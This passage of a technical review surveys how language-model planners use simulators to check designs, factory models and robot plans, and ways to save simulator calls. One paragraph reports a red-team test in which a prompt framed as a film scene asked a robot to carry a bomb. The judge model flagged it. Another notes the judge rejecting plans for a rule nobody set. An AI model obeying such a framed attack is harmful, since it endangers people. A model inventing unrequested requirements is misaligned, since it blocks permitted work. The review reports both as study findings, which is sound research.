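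Even with repeated attempts, every model scored 0% on the five tasks on analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals. Models that used feedback to revise their designs still failed after ten rounds. Guo and colleagues classified the errors of three models across all fields. Missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints made up 55–67% of the errors, and faulty arithmetic made up at most 9%.

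Newer models have made some progress. *AnalogPortBench* (2026) tested six frontier models on porting (adapting an existing circuit to new conditions). The models ported simple circuits but rarely managed to redesign amplifiers with little voltage to spare, and only one reliably identified impossible specifications. Simulator feedback helped more than extra samples or longer reasoning.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026) scores designs on a continuous scale once they meet the hard constraints, because a pass mark doesn't show how good a design is. GPT-5.4 was the most consistent of the eight models tested on the benchmark's 47 tasks, but the benchmark remained difficult for all of them.

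The clearest evidence that these planners are useful comes from *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), in which an agent redesigned a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds a blood vessel open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the design but could run only 15 simulations. It reduced a measure of strain by a third, and the calls to the language model cost $19. Tosca, an industrial program that adjusts shapes, improved the original design by only a tenth before it stopped making progress.

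The agent's advantage depended on the size of the problem. On a single ring of the stent, with fewer values to set than simulations to run, a good Bayesian optimiser matched it. This fits SimulCost, where language models tuning one simulator setting usually used more computation than a simple scan. A scan takes little computation for one setting but becomes impractical for 1,650. The stent's improvement was also measured in simulation, so it doesn't yet show that the stent would last longer in a patient.

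### Factory models that run and are wrong

Engineers planning a production line often need a new simulation before they have a plan to check. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) studied which errors remain in agent-built simulations that run without trouble. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next, such as a part reaching a machine or a worker starting a break. One of their 18 tasks was to model four machines in a row, with room for three waiting parts between each machine and the next.

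Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 243 attempts. The researchers had written a reference model for every task and set the pass mark in advance. A model counted as valid if its output rates and machine use were within 5% of the reference, and its queues and waiting times within 15%.

Of the 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models and six ended at the token limit. The other 30 produced models that built and ran normally but gave wrong answers, so a build-and-run check could not catch them. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves, such as whether parts vanish or a worker is busy at a stopped machine.

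| Error | Wrong models | Flagged by the behavioural checks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted an operator as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Doubled a demand figure that was already doubled | 9 | 0 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Added a priority rule that the task didn't contain | 2 | 0 |
| Misread how a forklift handles parts | 1 | 0 |

Of the 237 models that ran, 87% were valid. Rejecting every model that the behavioural checks flagged would raise this share to at most 93%, but would also discard 21 valid models. Even 93% is optimistic, because the researchers already knew the agents' typical mistakes when they wrote the checks. The checks flagged only one wrong time unit, and they did so by chance, through a side effect of the short test run.

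The undetected errors came from misreading the task. In the doubled-demand task, the instructions said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. In all nine attempts, the planner doubled it again. Each resulting model was internally consistent, so no test of the model alone could find the error.

A wrong model can still lead to the right decision. Two agents read minutes as hours and predicted an output 60 times too low, yet both found the best way to divide storage space between the machines, because the error affected every option equally and did not change their ranking. Delivery dates based on the same models would have been badly wrong.

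The reference model can be wrong too. In a larger test, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a published, expert-built model of a workshop that welds parts for offshore wind turbine foundations. From a description of about 2,400 words, it wrote three separate Python versions, which predicted 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, while the original predicted 4.84. Because the three versions agreed with one another, the researchers examined the original step by step and found that one of its operations reserved the wrong crane.

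The corrected original gave 4.98 days, and nine new models that agents built from a corrected description came within 0.4% of it. Before the correction, the agents' models that came closest to the published figure were ones in which the agents had simplified some of the rules. Matching a reference is therefore weak evidence that a model is right when nobody has independently checked the reference.

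The study measured agreement between models, and nobody compared them with a working factory. One of the two researchers had helped build the original workshop model and had prepared the description the agents used.

### Robot plans in a rebuilt room

A robot in an unfamiliar room has no ready-made simulator. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, built one automatically from the robot's map of the objects around it. Their program finds or generates a three-dimensional model of each object and places it where the robot saw the object. A language model then assigns the actions the robot can perform on the object, such as opening, slicing or picking it up.

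The simulator runs the proposed plan and reports any action whose preconditions fail. For instance, a one-armed robot can't open a fridge while holding a mug. If the plan runs to the end, GPT-5 judges it by comparing the state of the room before and after, then labels it correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. The planner can revise its plan up to five times.

Three models each attempted five tasks five times. The tasks were to stack blocks in a given order or to slice vegetables and put them in a cooler.

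| Planner | Success at first | Success after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

Feedback from the simulator raised the success rate by an average of 39 percentage points. On the longest task, which takes at least 17 steps, GPT-5 never succeeded without the feedback and succeeded in four out of five attempts with it. Smaller models gained less from the same feedback.

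GPT-5 judged the plans using the simulator's report of what had changed in the room, which made its task easier than GPT-4's in the self-checking tests of 2024. Gauthier and colleagues checked its final verdicts by hand and found them accurate on these five tasks. Its feedback along the way was less reliable. Twice it rejected a tower of blocks for not being inside a box, although nobody had asked for that.

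The judge also detected dangers that preconditions don't cover. Seven times, it flagged plans for using a knife close to a person. A separate test used a prompt that presented an attack as a film scene, with instructions for the robot to carry a bomb to a laptop and switch it on. The judge flagged the plans as unfit to carry out, though it sometimes mislabeled them as incorrect instead of unsafe.

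These success rates come from a simplified world, where slicing a pepper only changes a line of text that records its state. The results show that feedback helped the planners order their actions and reach the stated goal in simulation, but not whether a real gripper could do the slicing.

### Plans carried out in the real world

Several studies from 2026 tested simulator-checked plans on real robots. *Objectives as Policies* (2026) measured how often success in simulation carries over to a real robot. A vision-language model wrote programs that scored a robot's possible motions, and a controller chose motions that scored well. With up to five rounds of feedback, 95% of trials succeeded in simulation. The researchers then took 20 programs that had passed, moved the objects, and ran each program twice on a real robot. 32 of the 40 runs succeeded.

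The researchers suspect that poor estimates of friction caused many of the failures. The robot held a 3D-printed cup firmly in simulation, but the real cup slipped out of its grip. The simulator also treated every object as rigid.

Reliability also depends on accurate object shapes. *VerifLM* (2026) describes a system that uses an edited picture of the scene to work out where objects should go, then checks the result for physical faults. With accurate object models, the system found an acceptable arrangement in 160 of 216 trials across nine tasks, and the robot achieved 155 of them. When the system had to reconstruct the shapes itself, it found 146 acceptable arrangements and the robot achieved 130. In one task, it sometimes reconstructed one cup too large and another too small, so they could not stack.

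Even a correct plan can fail if the robot carries it out badly. *Verify2Act* (2026) used a learned model of the scene as its simulator and tested plans for moving blocks. Checking raised the share of correct plans from 93.3% to 100%, but the robot completed only 83.3% of the tasks. Most of the remaining failures came from the robot's basic skills.

In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the checking process itself. They recorded one successful demonstration of each of eight tasks and used GPT-6 Astra to rebuild the objects in a simulator. They checked the rebuilt scene by replaying the robot's recorded movements and seeing whether the simulated objects moved as the real ones had. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote a control program and revised it after simulated failures.

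The finished programs succeeded in 97% of new layouts in simulation, compared with 27% for programs written without practice. On four real robots, they succeeded in 223 of 280 trials, or 80%. The 97% and 80% aren't directly comparable, because the 97% is for one robot. In matched trials on two of the robots, simulation and reality gave the same outcome 95% of the time for one robot and 90% for the other.

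Small errors in the rebuilt scene could ruin this agreement. When objects were scaled wrongly by 10% or the table was 2 centimetres too low, programs that always succeeded in the correct scene failed every time on several tasks. The pass criterion mattered just as much, and a program that knocked a carton flat scored 100% when the criterion was loosely worded.

Results also vary with the choice of tasks. *CoEnv* (2026) reports a 77% success rate on three tasks for a system that retries plans for several robot arms in a simulator before using the real arms. Two earlier systems, one of them SIMPACT, reached 20% and 40% on the same tasks. SIMPACT had averaged 71% on the tasks in its own study.

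In December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars and, two days later, another 246 metres, along routes that Claude had planned from images taken in orbit. Before the drives, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA. They also reviewed the routes. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes one change at a narrow passage, where ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly. The drives are good evidence that the whole process works, including the engineers' review, but two successes are too few to estimate a failure rate.

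### Comparing like with like

The headline figures from these studies answer different questions, so ranking them against one another would be a mistake.

| Study | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, satellites | Valid | 23 to 35 of 35 plans |
| Wang and colleagues, satellites | Valuable in simulation | Best agent ahead of the solvers in four of seven families |
| Guo and colleagues, engineering | Valid, including performance targets | 34%, or almost 60% after ten rounds on a subset |
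| *Frontier-Eng*, engineering | Valuable in simulation | Difficult for all eight models |
| *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* | Valuable in simulation | Strain measure reduced by a third |
| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, factories | Valid, judged against a reference model | 207 of 243 models |
| Gauthier and colleagues, household tasks | Valid and reaching the goal in simulation | 12% to 88% |
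| *VerifLM*, robots | Valid, then working in reality | 74%, then 72% |
| *Verify2Act*, robots | Valid, then working in reality | 100%, then 83% |
| *Objectives as Policies*, robots | Working in reality, after passing in simulation | 32 of 40 runs |
| Sun and colleagues, robots | Working in reality | 223 of 280 trials |
| *CoEnv*, robots | Working in reality | 77% |
| NASA, Mars rover | Working in reality, after human review | Two drives out of two |

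The most useful figure for someone deciding whether to act on an approved plan is the share of approved plans that then worked. This share was 80% in *Objectives as Policies*, 83% in *Verify2Act*, and between 76% and 89% for SIMPACT. In *VerifLM*, it was 97% with accurate object models and 89% without them. All of these figures come from short tasks, mostly on a table top, in which a failure did little damage and the researchers recorded only whether the robot succeeded.

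Nobody has put the satellite plans, the stent or the factory models into practice, so there is no comparable figure for them. GPT-5.4's 35 valid plans out of 35 therefore don't make it a more reliable planner than a robot system that succeeds in four trials out of five.

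## Ways to need fewer simulator calls

A planner can save simulator calls by proposing better candidates or by discarding bad ones before they reach the simulator. It can also use a cheaper program in the simulator's place. Most of these methods need practice runs, training or programming in advance. If that preparation costs S, and the average cost of a task then falls from c₀ to c₁, the method pays for itself after

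n = S / (c₀ − c₁)

tasks. The costs can be in simulator calls, dollars or hours, as long as all three use the same unit. The choice of unit matters, because a method can save calls and still lose money, for example when it replaces a fast physics engine with a slow language model.

### Keeping notes from earlier tasks

Most verifier loops start every task from nothing, even if the planner solved a nearly identical one an hour earlier. The notes that helped the agent through the catapult puzzle came from HExA, a method that Chandra and colleagues designed to avoid this waste. It works as follows:

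1. A language model called the actor attempts a batch of practice puzzles, using the simulator to run experiments. Each attempt gets a reward between −1 and 1, which depends on whether it succeeded and how efficiently.
2. A language model called the evolver compares good attempts with bad ones and writes notes. A skill describes what to do and when. A mistake record describes a common failure, its likely cause and a remedy.
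3. The notes go into a skill bank of limited size, so the evolver has to merge, rewrite or delete old notes as new evidence arrives.
4. The actor receives the highest-rated notes in its prompt for the next batch, and the cycle repeats.
5. After the last batch, the bank stays fixed while the actor works on new puzzles.

None of this changes the model's weights. In the catapult puzzle, the agent followed one skill's advice to start from a height of −0.5, which gives the longest throw, and to halve the interval if the ball flies too far. That skill is based on four practice puzzles and has a rating of 0.93.

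The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on new puzzles from the two hardest Interphyre levels, with experiments allowed in both conditions. The last row is the average number of turns divided by the success rate.

| | Catapult, no notes | Catapult, HExA | Pass the Parcel, no notes | Pass the Parcel, HExA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 11% | 83% | 20% | 96% |
| Turns per puzzle | 23.1 | 12.5 | 18.7 | 5.8 |
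| Turns per solved puzzle | 210 | 15 | 94 | 6 |

With HExA, GPT-6 Astra solved 100% of the puzzles on one of these levels and 76% on the other, and it used about 45% fewer turns.

The practice also takes turns. Suppose that it covers 50 puzzles, the number that Chandra and colleagues used when they compared HExA with ordinary training, and that every attempt takes all 25 permitted turns. The set-up cost S is then 1,250 turns. On the catapult level, the notes save 10.6 turns per puzzle, so

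n = 1,250 / (23.1 − 12.5) ≈ 118 puzzles.

This calculation counts a failed puzzle the same as a solved one. If only solutions count, practice reduces the number of turns per solution from 210 to 15, and after about seven solved puzzles it has saved as many turns as it used. Turns are only a rough measure of simulator calls, since the actor uses some of them to inspect the scene.

The notes add about 2,400 tokens to the catapult prompt, or about 30,000 per puzzle if the whole prompt is sent to the model again at every turn, before any caching discount. Two other ways of remembering past attempts added 6,500 and 10,100 tokens to the prompt and solved fewer catapult puzzles (63% and 49%, respectively). Chandra and colleagues also found that HExA used fewer tokens in total than either method when they included the tokens used to build the bank.

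Good notes can make detailed feedback almost unnecessary. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved an average of 91% of the puzzles across the two levels when it had the full set of simulator tools, and 90% when it had only a pass-or-fail verdict. An engineer could therefore run detailed experiments during practice and skip most of them afterwards.

Notes can fail when the task changes. On the Two Body level, the success rate was 50.0% with notes for that level, 9.3% with notes of similar length from a different level, and 12.0% without notes.

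The evolver can adapt notes to a new level, but they help less than notes from practice on that level. It used the banks from three easier levels and a written description of the catapult level to produce a new bank without any catapult practice. Success on the catapult level rose from 11% to 44%, a little under half of the improvement that catapult practice gave. Practice on the easier levels also uses simulator calls, which are an added expense unless the planner has to solve those levels anyway.

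The main alternative to notes is training the model's weights. With a small open model on two easier levels, reinforcement learning needed 3.2 and 1.5 times as much practice as HExA to reach the same results. Those results were poor (23% and 12%), so a weak model may not gain much from either method. The notes also stop improving after a while.

### Learning a substitute for the simulator

A program that has learned to predict the simulator's results, often called a world model, can screen candidates before the real simulator runs them. Suppose that 4% of candidates are good, so an ordinary loop needs 25 simulator calls on average. If the world model passes a share T of the good candidates and a share F of the bad ones, the average number of simulator calls per success is

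1 + (1 − p)F / (pT).

With T at 80% and F at 20%, this comes to 7 simulator calls. The planner has to write about 31 candidates instead of 25, because the world model rejects some good ones. If T and F are equal, the screening saves no simulator calls.

In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) built a world model for their own DeepPHY puzzles. They trained a small open vision-language model to propose actions in PHYRE and I-PHYRE, then trained a second copy to predict whether an action would succeed.

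The world model's training data came from the simulator. For each training puzzle, a program found all the permitted actions that worked and chose an equal number that failed. It ran each one and saved five frames of the result. A larger vision-language model described what happened, and people corrected the descriptions.

For each new puzzle, the planner proposes up to 32 candidates, and a search uses the world model to choose among them. In PHYRE, the world model also rates 12 slightly shifted versions of a placement, and the search favours placements that would still work after a small shift. Only the chosen candidate goes to the simulator.

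The table shows success rates within the full number of attempts for the best trained planner, a 7-billion-parameter model, and for o3, which had no such training. In the last column, o3 acted as its own world model.

| World | Trained planner | With trained world model | o3 | o3 predicting its own results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 43.2% | 45.6% | 30.8% | 25.6% |
| I-PHYRE | 90.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 76.7% |
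| Kinetix | 19.2% | 19.0% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Pooltool (billiards) | 69.0% | 71.0% | 25.7% | 22.0% |
| Angry Birds | 45.6% | 47.1% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Cut the Rope | 17.1% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 16.5% |

The trained world model helped in five of the six worlds, including three it had not been trained on, but never by much more than four percentage points. o3 did worse in all six worlds when it relied on its own predictions, just as GPT-4 often did worse when it checked its own answers.

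Training the planner made a much larger difference. Without any world model, the same model solved 10.1% of the PHYRE puzzles before training and 43.2% afterwards. Part of the benefit of simulator practice can therefore come from the planner learning to propose better plans.

The world model saved very few simulator calls on PHYRE. It raised success from 14.6% to 14.9% on the first attempt and from 43.2% to 45.6% within ten attempts. If the gains within two to nine attempts fell between those two gains, the world model saved at most about 0.2 calls per puzzle. The test allowed 512 placements, so finding every solution to one training puzzle by brute force takes 512 calls. Unless those solutions were already stored, the world model would need more than 2,000 later puzzles to save that many calls.

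The search may also query the world model more than 400 times to choose one placement, while the real engine needs only a fraction of a second per run. With a slower simulator, each avoided call would save more time, but generating the training data would take longer by the same factor. At two hours per run, 512 runs would take about six weeks on one machine.

A substitute for the simulator is more likely to work when the planner makes thousands of similar decisions. In *GAPL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that drives a simulated car by choosing among five actions, such as speeding up or turning left. They first ran random actions in the simulator and trained a small network to predict each action's effect on progress, crash risk, energy use and comfort.

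GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, estimates the same four effects from a description of the traffic. Another network learns to adjust those estimates to be closer to the first network's predictions. The controller then learns by trial and error, with a reward that combines both sets of estimates with the simulator's own score.

More simulator data made the car follow its target path more closely. At an intersection, the average deviation was 13.88 when the first network had no simulator samples, 12.41 when it had 8,000, and 9.52 when it had 24,000. The deviation was still falling at 24,000 samples, the largest number tested. Across four traffic scenes, removing the simulator-trained predictions raised the average deviation by 3.05, and removing the language model raised it by 1.74.

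The preparation could quickly save as many simulator runs as it uses. If each sample takes one run, the 24,000 samples take as many runs as simulating all five actions at 4,800 decisions, which is about 11 minutes of driving at the system's seven to eight decisions per second. Training the controller takes additional runs.

Each decision takes 125 to 138 milliseconds, compared with at least 612 for the other language-model planners in the test. Cui and colleagues count one language-model call per decision, though they also describe averaging three answers for each traffic scene. Even three calls would be fewer than the 5 to 12 that the other planners made.

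The prediction network stays fixed after its training on random driving. As the controller improves, it reaches situations that random driving seldom produced, and the predictions may be worse there. The car still crashed in 5.2% of the intersection runs, compared with 5.8% for the best alternative. All these results come from the simulator, so they don't show how the controller would handle a real road.

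### Simulating the options before the model chooses

If the simulator is fast and the planner has only a few possible actions, a program can simulate them all in advance. *APEX* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the simulated outcome of every available action before it chose one. This saves calls to the language model, because the planner gets the consequences of its options without first proposing a bad one. It doesn't reduce simulator calls, though, and will often increase them.

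One test was a version of Tetris with 15 blocks per game. GPT-4o cleared no lines by itself. With the simulated outcomes, it cleared an average of 1.4 lines, and the researchers estimated the maximum was three. The average number of holes beneath the blocks fell from 33.4 to 2.8.

In another test, the model had to steer a robot past moving obstacles in MuJoCo. With the simulated outcomes, GPT-4o's share of runs without a collision rose from 0% to 100% at medium difficulty and from 0% to 60% on the hard setting. All the success rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests only five runs per setting. Other versions of the system with GPT-4o scored between 0% and 40% on the hard setting, so the 60% is uncertain.

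The simulations took little time compared with the model. On physics questions about several moving objects, a run with time steps of a thousandth of a second took 0.076 seconds, and 97% of the answers were correct. Steps ten times as long cut the time to 0.013 seconds but lowered accuracy to 80%. For projectiles, the same change lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%. In the obstacle test, the versions with GPT-4o usually took about a second per decision, so a faster but less accurate simulation would have saved very little time.

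The number of options limits this approach. With four actions per step, there are more than a million possible ten-step plans, and a choice such as where to drop a ball has infinitely many options. Huang and colleagues didn't test a program that simply picks the best simulated outcome, so it isn't clear how much the language model contributed. In Tetris, for example, a few lines of code could choose the placement that leaves the fewest holes.

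### Giving the search to an optimiser

Many engineering problems have too many options to simulate them all, and each run is slow. A conventional optimiser can handle the numbers but doesn't take into account what they mean. *LLM-Assisted Optimization for Simulation-Based Redesign* (Song, Michalek and McComb, 2026) studied how to divide the work between an optimiser and a language model.

Their example was a battery pack for an electric car. Each task started from a good existing design and changed one thing: the price of a material, the space available, the charging time or the energy the car needs. A design had five variables, including the battery chemistry, the thickness of an electrode and the number of cells in a module. The BatPaC simulator calculated each design's cost and checked whether it met the requirements, and each search could run the simulator up to 20 times.

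The researchers used Qwen3.5 in three sizes and gave it three roles. They compared each method with optimisers that started from the existing design. The table shows how often each method found a valid design for the fast-charging task. It also shows in how many of 96 comparisons across all four tasks the method was significantly better or worse than an optimiser at finding valid designs. The last two columns are medians for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

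| The model's role | Valid design, fast charging | Better / worse, out of 96 | Tokens per search | Model time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which variables to leave unchanged | 72% | 17 / 43 | 5,750 | 37 seconds |
| Suggest three starting designs | 69% | 30 / 0 | 14,480 | 413 seconds |
| Propose every design itself | 77% | 35 / 3 | 254,678 | 592 seconds |

The optimisers alone found a valid fast-charging design in 35% of searches.

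Fixing some variables makes the search smaller, which helps if the model chooses the right ones. For fast charging, the best design differed from the old one only in the electrode's thickness, and the model always left that variable free. For the car that needed more energy, the number of modules in a row had to change. Every search that kept this number fixed failed because it excluded every valid design. Letting the model choose which variables to fix succeeded in 27% of searches on that task, compared with 61% for optimisers that started from the old design.

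Suggesting starting points is safer because the optimiser can move away from a bad suggestion. Starting from the model's suggestions was never significantly worse than starting from the old design. But in SimulCost, an overcautious first guess made the search use more computation, so the result depends on how well the model understands the particular problem.

Song and colleagues report that the language-model methods found a valid design in 39% of searches after four simulator calls, while the optimisers needed 20 calls to reach the same rate. This comparison favours the language-model methods, because half of the optimisers' set-ups started from random designs rather than the existing one.

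A fairer comparison for the high-energy task gives a similar saving. Half of the searches with suggested starting points found a valid design within 4 calls, while optimisers that started from the old design needed 17. At 6.5 seconds per run, avoiding 13 calls saves about 85 seconds. The largest model took 413 seconds to suggest the starting points, so it made the whole search slower. It would save time only if a simulation took more than about 32 seconds. With a two-hour simulation, it would save 26 hours of simulation and add seven minutes of model time.

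A larger model helped most when the model proposed every design itself. The largest version found valid designs in every search on the fast-charging and high-energy tasks. It also used about a third as many tokens as the smallest version, which often proposed designs it had already tried. All of these results come from one battery simulator and a limit of 20 calls, and the optimisers might do as well with a higher limit.

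### Letting the agent write the simulator

If the right simulator is too slow or doesn't exist, the agent can try to write one. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldSolver* on 168 tasks from computer-graphics research, such as smoke rising in a room, water flowing around an arch and balls swinging in a Newton's cradle. Each agent received a description and the code for the scene, and had 30 minutes to write the part that calculates the motion. It could not use an existing physics engine.

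The researchers scored each program from 0 to 100. For half of the score, GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well a video of the simulation matched the description. The other half came from calculations that tested whether the simulation obeyed physical rules, such as keeping the total mass constant and not letting solid objects pass through each other. A program that failed to run scored zero.

| Model | Average score | Programs that produced a simulation | Programs that scored at least 60 |
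|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7 | 79% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.7 | 38–54% | 14% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 17.1 | 38% | 8% |

Even for the best model, only half of the programs that ran reached a score of 60. A program could reach 60 without being physically right, for example by scoring 90 for appearance and 30 for physics. The video judge was also one of the models in the test, so it may have favoured its own work.

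These scores probably understate what an agent could achieve with more freedom. The instructions encouraged the agents to submit early, after checking that the code compiled and making at most two rounds of corrections. An agent that could run its program, study the results and use an established engine would have a much easier job.

Writing the code is quick compared with running a slow simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 8.9 minutes per task. If 41% of its programs are good enough and attempts are independent, getting a usable one takes about 22 minutes on average, so replacing a single two-hour simulator run would save more time than that. But this assumes that someone can tell the good programs from the bad ones. The benchmark used hidden tests for this. An engineer would need real measurements or runs of a trusted simulator, and obtaining them may be most of the set-up work.

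A home-made simulator doesn't have to be perfect if a trusted one does the final check, as in the best of the satellite-planning runs. Errors in the home-made simulator can waste calls or hide good plans, but a plan that fails the final check is still rejected.
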